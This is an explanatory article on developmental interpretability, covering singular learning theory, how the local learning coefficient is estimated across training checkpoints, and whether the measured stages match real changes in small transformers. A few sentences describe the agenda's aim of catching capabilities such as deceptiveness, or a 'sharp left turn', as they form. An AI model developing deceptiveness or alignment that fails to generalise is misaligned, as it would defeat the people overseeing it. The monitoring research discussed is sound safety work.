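# Developmental interpretability as a way to detect phase transitions and sudden capability gains in AI training

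## What developmental interpretability proposes and the theory it rests on

Developmental interpretability is an AI safety research agenda, begun in July 2023, that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Most other interpretability research examines networks after training has finished. The agenda takes its mathematics from singular learning theory (SLT), which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Proponents of developmental interpretability hope to find the points in training at which a network changes qualitatively, so that they can detect dangerous capabilities while they are still developing.

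A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step uses a small batch of data to estimate how the loss changes with each parameter, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training.

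Particular abilities can appear abruptly during training, even though the overall loss often falls smoothly. The standard example is the induction circuit in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Two kinds of attention head (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) work together in this circuit to let the model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in its input. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues tracked language models through training and found that these heads formed within a short window, during which the models also became much better at learning from context.

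### The 2023 proposal

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) used that result as one of two motivating examples. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote it with Stan van Wingerden and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne. They wanted to detect when structural changes happen during training, locate each change in a subset of the weights, and work out how it fits with the network's existing structures. This alone would tell evaluators when and where to look. Ideally, developers could also stop misaligned values or a capability like deceptiveness from forming, or abort the run. Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, described the aim as tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities".

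The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by the steps by which it forms. Mechanistic interpretability, a neighbouring field, usually breaks a finished network down into features and circuits. Hoogland and colleagues credited Naomi Saphra with a similar, earlier proposal to study checkpoints. They added the emphasis on phase transitions, with a mathematical definition taken from SLT.

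They gave three reasons for that emphasis. First, phase transitions exist. Besides the induction circuit, they cited work on how the chess program AlphaZero acquires chess concepts, and the Toy Model of Superposition, a tiny network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues built to study how networks pack many features into few dimensions. Second, transitions should be easy to find, because in physics measurable quantities change sharply at a transition and large-scale order appears. Third, transitions may be universal, with different networks forming the same structures much as different mice grow the same organs. Without some universality, findings about one network would be of little help in understanding another.

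John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented under the post that its three arguments undersold the case for studying transitions. He argued that between transitions a network changes slowly enough for observers to extrapolate its behaviour, but that extrapolation fails at a transition, which makes transitions the moments that matter for safety. The extreme version of this worry is Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", a feared point at which an AI's capabilities generalize widely and its alignment does not. Wentworth's argument is better than the original three, which mostly explain why transitions would be convenient to study.

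The near-term plan had two phases. In the first, six months of "sanity checks", the group would assemble a library of transitions and use existing tools to test the key ideas on them. It would start with the toy model and the induction circuit, then move to networks, from vision to code, whose final structure other researchers had already worked out. In these networks, it would look for transitions over training, save checkpoints there, and compare what it found with the known final structure. In the second phase, the group would develop new tools that could give more detailed information about what had formed.

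Hoogland and colleagues also listed four ways in which the agenda could fail:

- Too infrequent: a few large structures such as the induction circuit form in transitions, while the network picks up almost everything else gradually.
- Too frequent: some part of the weights is almost always in transition, and nobody has a good way to triage.
- Too large: transitions involve most of the model, so each one means interpreting the whole network again.
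- Too isolated: important structures do form in transitions, but they never add up to an account of the final model.

They had some evidence against the "too large" objection. Other researchers had found that networks can learn well even when training is restricted to a very low-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and that pruning many weights often does little harm. They had much less evidence about how often transitions occur. In its launch announcement, Timaeus, the nonprofit that grew out of the agenda, said the strongest critique it knew of was that, although transitions exist in training, nobody yet knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment.

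A reader of that announcement worried that a transition detector would fire all the time. One of the researchers replied that transitions probably come in a range of sizes and that the large ones are easier to see, so a flood of small ones was unlikely. The researcher conceded that the approach could also fail if there are a few big transitions, visible without any new theory, and everything that matters for alignment is among much smaller ones that take enormous compute to find. This possibility is arguably worse than the four on the list, because early successes on big transitions would not rule it out.

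### Three meanings of "phase transition"

People use the term for at least three different things.

One is an S-shaped loss curve, in which the loss stays on a plateau, drops quickly, and settles on a lower plateau within a single training run. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) defined this more precisely as a "dynamical transition" in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. In a dynamical transition, SGD spends a while near one critical point of the loss (where the slope is zero) and later arrives near another without visiting a third in between.

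Another is a jump with model scale. Researchers compare finished models of increasing size and find an ability in the large ones that the small ones lack. The comparison doesn't follow any single network as it changes, so it doesn't show when during training the ability appeared.

Bayesian inference uses the data to assign a probability to every parameter setting, rather than choosing a single one. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. In SLT, a phase transition is a sudden shift of the posterior from one region of parameter space to another as the number of data samples, n, passes a critical value. This definition does not involve an optimizer or training steps.

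Confusion among these meanings came up in the comments on the launch of Timaeus. A commenter asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in the training of networks larger than toys, and suggested that the induction curve might be S-shaped for a more mundane reason, such as several components having to improve together. The commenter also complained that people seldom make clear whether they mean an S-shaped curve or something more precise. A claim about the mechanism behind such a curve needs separate evidence. Murfet largely agreed, saying that the link between dynamical and Bayesian transitions was not obvious and that the existence of Bayesian transitions in non-toy networks was "not established yet", but thought reasonable confidence was justified.

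The agenda nevertheless relies on a conjecture by Hoogland and colleagues that most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions over training are phase transitions in the SLT sense. They reasoned that the shape of the loss landscape governs both where SGD travels and where the posterior concentrates. Chen and colleagues turned this into the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which holds that each dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two regions. A Bayesian transition need not have a corresponding dynamical one, since the two regions can be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss that SGD will not cross.

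Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who later reviewed the 2023 post, counted this link as one of two missing pieces in SLT. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so SGD must be doing something else. The other missing piece is an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. Kosoy also doubted that transitions should be central, because SLT might explain how networks generalize whether or not they learn in jumps. The link is still missing. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether SLT's geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

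A smaller problem is that the original argument mixes two kinds of phase transition. Murfet classed the Bayesian transition as first-order in the physicist's sense, like boiling, where a system jumps between two distinct states. But the 2023 post based its points about easy detection and universality on second-order transitions, like a magnet losing its magnetism as it warms, where the change is continuous and fluctuations grow without limit. The point about detection still holds, since a jump is also easy to see if you measure the right quantity. The point about universality is weaker, because physicists normally speak of universality classes for second-order transitions.

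### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

Classical statistics assumes that near the best parameter setting the loss looks like a bowl, rising in every direction. Neural networks violate this assumption. If the weight leading out of a unit is zero, the weights leading into it can take any value and the network's output stays the same. SLT's term for this is degeneracy, which means that the parameters can change in some directions without changing the loss.

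Degeneracy comes in degrees, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures it. Take a setting w\* that has the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the loss at w\* by at most ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does this volume, and it does so in a regular way:

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c does not affect it, and the multiplicity m contributes only a slowly varying correction. When λ is low, many good settings remain even under a strict tolerance.

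A model with a single parameter w, whose best value is 0, illustrates this. If the loss is w², the values of w within tolerance ε run from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2). The length of this interval scales as ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length scales as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If the loss does not depend on w, every value in the neighbourhood is within any tolerance, so λ = 0. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the w² interval by a factor of 100 and the w⁴ interval by a factor of 10, but does not change the interval for the constant loss.

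When the loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions to λ add. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, for which λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The contributions do not add for a product such as w₁²w₂², whose low-loss region is a cross along both axes. The area of this region scales as ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 with multiplicity m = 2.

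Hoogland and colleagues warn against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a valley. A loss of 100w² makes a much narrower valley than w², yet both have λ = 1/2, because the interval of w with loss below a given threshold shrinks at the same rate in both as the threshold falls. The usual curvature measures can't replace the LLC, because they rely on second derivatives and can't distinguish w⁴ from a parameter with no effect on the loss. The second derivative at the minimum is zero in both cases.

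The learning coefficient λ can be thought of as half the number of parameters a model effectively uses. If the loss rises quadratically in all d parameter directions around a solution, then λ = d/2. In singular models λ is smaller, often much smaller. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects this to compression, since a model with λ below d/2 can be far more compressible than its parameter count suggests. In Bayesian learning with n training examples, the leading term of the generalization error is λ/n, so degenerate solutions, which have lower λ, tend to do better on new data.

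The Toy Model of Superposition is small enough that λ can be calculated exactly. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied, a network with 18 parameters compresses six features into two dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in some solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The hexagon uses all six arrows. Only rotating the whole figure leaves its loss unchanged, so it has 17 effective parameters, and λ is half that number, 8.5. The pentagon represents only five features. The sixth feature's two weights and bias can vary within limits without changing the loss, which removes three more effective parameters and lowers λ to 7. The pentagon has a higher loss than the hexagon, 0.069 compared with 0.048.

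### Free energy and the sudden shift

So the pentagon is simpler and the hexagon more accurate. Which one holds the posterior depends on n.

Before any data, Bayesian inference starts from a prior φ(w) over parameter settings. After n samples with average loss L(w), the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)) φ(w). Adding up this weight over a region and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy, F. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Watanabe proved that for large n, leaving out smaller terms,

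F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the loss at the region's best setting, λ is the LLC there and the logarithm is natural.

The second term can be derived roughly as follows. With n samples, settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n are barely distinguishable. The region's total weight is therefore about exp(−nL) times the volume of settings within 1/n of the best, and by the definition of the LLC that volume scales as n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this product is nL + λ log n. The formula from classical statistics has d/2 in place of λ, so it penalizes a network even for parameters that have no effect.

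The jump happens because the two terms grow at different speeds. In a hypothetical example, region A has loss 0.05 and λ = 10, while region B has loss 0.04 and λ = 30.

| Samples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Region with more posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 592 | 676 | A |
| 19,800 | 1,089 | 1,089 | about equal |
| 40,000 | 2,106 | 1,918 | B |

With little data, B's advantage in loss does not outweigh its complexity. But that advantage grows in proportion to n, while the complexity penalty grows only with log n, so B must eventually become more probable. The change is quick because free energy is on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1. At n = 19,200 the odds favour A by roughly 190 to 1, and at n = 20,400 they favour B by roughly 250 to 1. A 6 per cent increase in data moves nearly all of the posterior from A to B, although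 the loss landscape does not change.

B had to have the higher λ for this to happen, because a region with both lower loss and lower λ would have led from the start, at least as far as these two terms go. *Patterning* (2026), a paper on shaping a network's internals through its training data, notes that when two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the simpler one, which has the lower LLC. So when more data shifts the posterior from one region to another, it moves towards lower loss and a higher LLC. If training resembles this process, a sudden fall in loss should come with a rise in the LLC. Researchers can look for that at successive checkpoints, provided they can estimate the LLC of a real network.

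Watanabe's formula holds in the limit of large n, so it may be inaccurate at a particular n. Chen and colleagues checked it on the polygons, where it predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600. When they sampled from the posterior at different values of n, they saw the switch between 600 and 700. They advised against reading much into the comparison below about n = 400. This is good agreement for a network of 18 parameters, and it confirms the Bayesian half of the conjecture in a case where every quantity is available.

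Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus in October 2023 to pursue this work, with a grant of $142,000. In June 2026, its researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to found a nonprofit named Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Geoffrey Irving and the other founders renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a startup was already called Sequent. Resolution's first funding was a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

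## How the local learning coefficient is measured during training

Nobody can directly compute the volume that defines the LLC for a realistic network, so researchers estimate the LLC by wandering at random around each checkpoint and recording how much the loss rises. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Starting from each checkpoint, run stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent, to collect nearby parameter settings.
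3. Average the loss over those settings, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by a constant. The result is the estimated LLC.
4. Plot the estimates against training time.
5. Mark the plateaus in the curve. A stretch between two plateaus is a developmental stage.
6. Look for what changed in the network's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

Only the last step requires any idea of what the network is learning.

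### The estimator

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the estimator that most of this work uses:

λ̂ = nβ (average sampled loss − loss at the checkpoint)

The hat marks an estimate, n is the number of data samples, and w\* is the checkpoint. The sampler is designed to draw each parameter setting w with a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²). The inverse temperature β sets how strongly sampling is weighted toward low loss, so a lower β lets the sampler move further. The second term in the exponent, the localization, keeps the samples near the checkpoint, and γ sets its strength.

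Suppose n = 100,000 and β = 1/ln n, so nβ ≈ 8,686. If the sampled parameter settings have an average loss 0.004 above the checkpoint's, then λ̂ ≈ 8,686 × 0.004 ≈ 35. This is the same value as for a model with 70 parameters whose loss rises quadratically from its minimum in every direction.

This works because Langevin noise gives every quadratic direction the same average excess loss, 1/(2nβ), just as heat gives every vibration in a solid the same average energy. Multiplying by nβ gives that direction's contribution to the LLC, 1/2. A quartic direction gets half as much excess loss, so it contributes 1/4.

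Formally, the estimate comes from solving the free energy formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n, for λ. F is intractable to compute, but Watanabe showed that the average of nL over the sampled settings matches F in its leading terms when β = 1/log n. A sampler can measure that average, which is why 1/log n is the standard choice of β.

Each SGLD step adds three things to the parameters: a move down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise whose variance is the step size ε. Older samplers compute the gradient on the whole dataset, then accept or reject each step to correct numerical errors. SGLD does neither, so a sampling step takes roughly as much compute as a training step, but its estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) therefore compared SGLD with one of the older samplers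 on a small network, using datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples, and found that their estimates agreed.

### Choosing the settings

The formula is short, but the answer depends on settings that can go wrong in either direction.

| Setting | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | The chain of samples spreads too slowly and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors inflate the estimate or crash the chain |
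| Localization γ | The chain escapes to a region of lower loss and the estimate may turn negative | The pull outweighs the loss and the estimate stops reflecting the landscape |
| Inverse temperature β | The chain covers too wide a region for a local measurement | The gradient drowns out the noise and chains must be much longer |
| Steps per chain | The loss is still rising when averaging begins and the estimate is too low | Compute goes to waste and the chain has more chances to escape |

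Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. To tune it, they calculate the acceptance probability that an older sampler would use, only to gauge numerical error, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. Their appendix reverses the remedies, since a low acceptance probability calls for a smaller step. They also want the loss along the chain to be flat before averaging starts, because even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate of the coefficient. In their experiments on image classifiers, they discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain.

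Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to m/log m, where m is the batch size, instead of the standard n/log n. Under the standard rule, the gradient term grows with n, so the step size has to shrink to keep the chain stable, and the noise becomes too weak for the chain to explore. With batches of 100, their nβ is about 22, whereas the standard rule gives about 72,000 for a million samples. Their sampler therefore ranges over a much wider region, and LLC values measured at different temperatures shouldn't be compared.

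The choice of γ is the least principled of the hyperparameter choices. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the aim as capturing the volume of the minimum without including neighbouring minima, but nobody knows beforehand where those are. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10 when there are problems with the sampling chains, yet they used 100 for a small language model, as did Hoogland and colleagues.

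How much this matters is easiest to see when the loss is exactly quadratic, a case for which Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula. A direction in which the loss has curvature μ contributes

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

With nβ = 8,686 again, a nearly flat direction with μ = 0.0001 contributes 0.23 to the estimate when γ = 1 and 0.004 when γ = 100. Researchers pick the localization strength γ by trial and error, and their choice determines whether the direction counts as partly used or unused. A large network can have many such directions. Ji and colleagues note that the standard method has no reference for how far the samples may move, and they found no localization strength that worked well in the language model Pythia-1B.

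Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of their language model. For a much smaller transformer trained on linear regression problems, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. They reset the random seed each time, so every checkpoint received the same sequence of noise and batches. This makes the LLC curve smoother without changing its overall shape.

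A negative estimate is the clearest sign of failure, since the LLC can't be negative. It means the chain found weights with lower loss than the checkpoint's. Divergent chains also produce exploding losses or NaN values. A subtler sign is an estimate that changes whenever the sampler's settings change. Hoogland and colleagues swept a grid of settings at the end of training, then rechecked their choice at earlier checkpoints, because settings that work well late in training can diverge earlier. Lau and colleagues removed the failed estimates from their image-classifier experiments by hand. Failures were rare, and removing them by hand does little harm in a study of finished runs, but a system monitoring a live run would have to distinguish failed chains from real changes in the network automatically.

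### Two assumptions that training breaks

The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum of the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at a local minimum, because the loss is still falling, so you would expect the sampler to keep moving toward lower loss.

Hoogland and colleagues argue that the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimator works even when a checkpoint is not at a critical point. Lau and colleagues obtained roughly correct values at points reached by SGD, which need not be exact minima, and estimates were also sensible throughout training in earlier work on the Toy Model of Superposition. In Hoogland and colleagues' own transformers, the estimates were stable once the localization was strong enough. They suggest that the procedure may be measuring the LLC of a different landscape, in which the current checkpoint is at a critical point, but they leave this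 as an open problem.

Support for the mid-training estimates comes mostly from their agreement with independent evidence about what the network has learned. Their stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint will make any estimate stable, including a meaningless one.

One way around the problem is to change the loss. Ji and colleagues measure how far the sampled network's predictions diverge from the checkpoint's. That divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of the new loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same approach for a related measure of volume, partly to avoid an "ad-hoc localizing term". However, the new quantity measures how tightly the parameters fix the network's current predictions, whether or not those predictions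 are any good, which is slightly different from what the original coefficient measures.

The theory also assumes that the loss is a negative log-likelihood over independent samples. A transformer's training loss averages its errors at every position in a text, and these errors are not independent because the contexts overlap. The first ten words, for example, are also part of the first eleven. Hoogland and colleagues showed that drawing the length of each context at random gives a proper likelihood. They compared LLC estimates from the two losses at selected checkpoints of the regression transformer. The estimates had the same ordering and nearly the same values, except at the final checkpoint, where the usual loss gave a higher LLC. This objection seems much less serious than the one about minima.

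### Drawing the stage boundaries

A raw LLC curve is noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues first smooth it with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for interpolating noisy data. They then calculate the slope with respect to the logarithm of training time, because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. A boundary is a checkpoint where this slope is zero.

At a peak or trough in the curve, the slope crosses zero, so the boundary is unambiguous. Where the curve levels off and then continues in the same direction, the slope may never quite reach zero. In these cases, the researchers mark a boundary where the size of the slope is both below a set threshold and at a local minimum. Without the local minimum requirement, one plateau could produce several adjacent boundaries.

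The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the threshold, and the use of log time. Log time makes no difference at a true peak or trough, where the slope is zero on either scale. It matters where the curve only levels off, because the slope in log time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the training time t, so the same threshold is stricter late in training. Once these choices are fixed, the rule can be applied without human judgement. On five training runs of the language model with different random seeds, it gave the same first four stages each time but split the last stage further in three of the runs. Because the smoothing uses checkpoints from after each boundary, the published rule would need changes to work on a run in progress.

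Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the more familiar Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They tracked two common summaries of curvature, the Hessian's trace and its largest eigenvalues, throughout the regression transformer's training. These revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. The curvature began to fall around step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise again around step 120,000 after both had been falling. The researchers attribute this to a few very steep directions, which dominate the Hessian statistics and hide changes in the many flatter ones. They add that the computation needed to estimate the LLC grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, while the full Hessian grows with the square of that number.

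This is a reasonable but limited case for the LLC. The LLC defined the boundaries, so the Hessian's failure to find them shows that the two measures differ, not which is better. In Ji and colleagues' formula for a purely quadratic loss, each direction contributes at most 1/2 however steep it is, whereas the trace adds up the curvatures without a cap. That alone could make the two measures diverge, even without the higher-order degeneracy that SLT emphasizes. A fairer comparison would use all the Hessian eigenvalues. The argument about compute applies only to the full matrix, since estimating a trace or a largest eigenvalue takes much less.

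### Checks against known values

Exact LLC values are known for only a few classes of model, so for most networks an estimate cannot be checked against the true value. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds for some networks with one hidden layer, which can show that an estimate is too high.

The main test case is the deep linear network, a stack of matrices with no nonlinear step between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate, and Miki Aoyagi has derived a formula for its learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 of these networks, with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and their estimates followed the formula across the whole range. The estimates were still accurate when they first trained the network with SGD and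 measured at the point it reached. The larger networks needed smaller step sizes and sampling chains of 50,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the smallest.

This test was incomplete because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while Lau and colleagues measured at one solution picked at random, whose true LLC could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed this by constructing solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. They tested five samplers on the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to 100 million parameters, and on typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

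Every sampler estimated the average LLC accurately at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its chains diverged. Plain SGLD also underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions, though it was accurate at typical ones. If the same bias holds in transformers, plain SGLD would exaggerate a fall in the LLC as a network becomes more degenerate.

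RMSProp-SGLD, which adjusts each parameter's step size according to the size of its recent gradients, performed best. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly, which is what matters for an LLC curve. Its failures are also easy to notice. When Hitchcock and Hoogland measured individual attention heads in a four-layer language model, too large a step size made RMSProp-SGLD return error values, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers with no obvious warning. This is a concern for the early results, including those of Hoogland and colleagues, which relied on plain SGLD.

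All this evidence is empirical. Existing proofs that SGLD converges apply only if the gradient's growth away from a solution stays within a certain limit, and deep linear networks with two or more layers provably exceed it. Nobody has yet explained why sampling near a solution works as well as it does.

### Scale and cost

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* estimated the LLC for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models published with their training checkpoints. The true values are unknown, so Einar Urdshals and colleagues used compression as an independent check, measuring how coarsely they could round a model's weights before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated LLCs tolerated less rounding, and the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports using the estimates to rank checkpoints, but it can't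 confirm their absolute values.

The largest model sampled in this way is a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores another model's answers during training. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used samples around it to measure how changes in the training data would shift its behaviour. The paper didn't estimate the model's LLC, so the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia remains the largest model with a published LLC curve. For 2025, Timaeus had aimed for tens of billions of parameters and possibly hundreds. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues still gave the Pythia models and the reward model as the scale the field had reached.

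Published figures for computing time come mostly from small models. Hoogland and colleagues took about 200 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to estimate the LLC at every checkpoint of a language model with 3 million parameters. Lau and colleagues had trained a very similar model and estimated its LLC once, which together took about half an hour on the same kind of chip. Measuring the whole run therefore took several hundred times as long as training the model. For repeat runs, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer sampling chains, which reduced the time to about 2 hours on a TPU, Google's AI chip.

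How practical the measurement is for large models depends on how many samples each checkpoint needs. According to Timaeus, sampling takes more memory than training, but the number of samples needed grows much more slowly than the model, and a few hundred from a handful of chains often give consistent results. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* gives a less optimistic assessment, that the sampler needs many passes through the data before it settles.

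If the sampling chains stop early at every checkpoint, estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be consistent but all too low. A curve of these estimates would still show when the LLC rises and falls, provided the error stays about the same throughout training. Nobody has shown that the error stays this steady in a large language model.

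## Whether the measured stages match real changes in networks

An LLC curve is only useful if the network really changes between the curve's plateaus. SLT's theorems can't guarantee this, because of the gap Kosoy pointed out between Bayesian inference and SGD. So the case for reading LLC curves as a record of development depends on experiments.

### SGD and the posterior in a toy model

The Toy Model of Superposition is small enough to compare the two processes directly. Chen and colleagues trained a six-feature version with SGD on 1,000 samples, starting near a square solution, which represents only four of the features. They also started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. In both experiments, the loss settled on plateaus that matched the polygon solutions and their variants, with sudden drops between plateaus. The estimated LLC rose as the loss fell, a pattern they call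 "opposing staircases".

So the same solutions shape both processes, but the transitions between them differ. In the posterior, the hexagon replaces the pentagon as n grows, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from one to the other. Their runs got no further than a variant of the pentagon in which the network outputs a small constant for the missing sixth feature. This variant has the same LLC as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss, 0.062 compared with 0.048. According to the free energy formula, ignoring constant terms, the hexagon should therefore have more posterior weight than this variant at every n.

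This result is still compatible with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because Chen and colleagues count any swap in the ranking of two regions as a Bayesian transition, even if a third region holds most of the posterior. By that standard, they found likely antecedents for all but two of the SGD transitions they saw, and the analysis of those two was inconclusive. But the standard is lenient enough that a drop in loss with a rise in the LLC will usually meet it, so the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that SGD moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. The researchers also chose starting points that would make transitions easy to see.

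### Two criticisms of the theory

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), alignment researcher Joar Skalse argues that SGD and Bayesian inference behave similarly in practice, and that the real problem is SLT's account of generalization. A large network could fit its training data with many functions that do badly on new data, yet training usually finds one that does well. The SLT explanation is that the posterior favours degenerate solutions, which are simple, and that simple solutions generalize. Skalse rejects the step from "degenerate" to "simple". Whether a degenerate region computes a simple function depends on how the model's parameters map to functions, and SLT's general theorems make almost no assumptions about that map.

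Skalse's example is a model of fourth-degree polynomials with 15 parameters, in which the coefficient of each higher power is a product of more parameters. Skalse claimed that this model would favour a complicated curve over a simple one. The example doesn't quite work, because if the data determine all five coefficients, each contributes 1/2 to λ whether it is zero or not. Every polynomial in the family then has λ = 5/2, and the multiplicity slightly favours those with more zero coefficients. But it is easy to build an example that does work, such as the one-parameter model (1 + w³)x⁴. If the true coefficient is 1, the loss rises as w⁶ and λ = 1/6. If it is 0, the loss rises quadratically and λ = 1/2, so x⁴ counts as simpler than the zero function by SLT's measure.

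In the comments on Skalse's post, Murfet accepted most of this. In Murfet's view, SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. Murfet also conceded that some popular explanations of SLT had misled readers on this point, and said that SLT was valuable for now as a way to understand phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there. The criticism therefore doesn't undermine the agenda's main aim, but it does mean that a low LLC can't be treated as proof that a network has learned something simple in the everyday sense.

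Dmitry Vaintrob makes a more serious criticism in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, where he argues that SLT's predictions can fail even when the learning is Bayesian. The theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the data grow without limit. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee that its formulas hold grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Exact degeneracy is also fragile, because a slight mismatch between the network and the ideal solution can make a flat direction curve very gently.

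One of Vaintrob's examples is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It is a standard task for studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly generalizes. Vaintrob cites an analysis based on mean-field theory, a method from physics, whose predictions matched experiments. To a first approximation, each neuron in the trained network is a random draw from the same distribution. The free energy then depends on that whole distribution rather than on a single degenerate point. The coefficient that the standard estimator measures can even be irrational, whereas an LLC must be a rational number.

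Vaintrob nevertheless likes the measurements. In work with Nina Panickssery on modular addition, the LLC estimate tracked the description length of the algorithm a network had learned, whether the network had memorized or generalized. Vaintrob would describe such results in terms from physics, as measurements of heat capacity and free energy, without assuming that singularities explain them. On this view, a good match between an LLC curve and a network's development is much better evidence for the measurement than for the theory behind it.

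### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues ran the main test of whether the measured stages match real changes in networks. They trained a language model with 3 million parameters in two layers of attention heads on ordinary text. They also trained a 50,000-parameter transformer on regression. It received lists of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule and had to work out the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the last value. The local learning coefficient (LLC) curves divided each training run into five stages.

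| Stage | Language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0–900: two-word statistics | Steps 0–1,000: predicts zero whatever the context |
| 2 | 900–6,500: common phrases; word position begins to matter | 1,000–40,000: learns to use the context |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500: previous-token heads form | 40,000–126,000: gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000: induction heads form; learning from context improves | 126,000–320,000: the same decline continues |
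| 5 | From 17,000: no significant change found | From 320,000: no significant change found |

The match is closest at the first boundary. The language model's predictions were nearest to two-word statistics at about the step where stage 1 ended on the LLC curve. The regression transformer's predictions came closest slightly after its first boundary to zero, which is the best guess for a network that ignores context. The language model's stages 3 and 4 also cover the formation of the induction circuit, which other researchers had described in the same architecture.

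This is good evidence that the curve reflects real changes in the network, though it is weaker than the count of eight stages out of ten suggests. The researchers drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes within each stage. A network changes in many ways at once early in training, so this search would probably find something even between badly placed boundaries. A stricter test would fix the list of measurements in advance and compare the LLC's boundaries with arbitrary ones. The researchers may have found no changes in the other two stages because nothing important happened, or because they had no measurement for what did. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim to have found every change, and they expect only large ones to produce plateaus.

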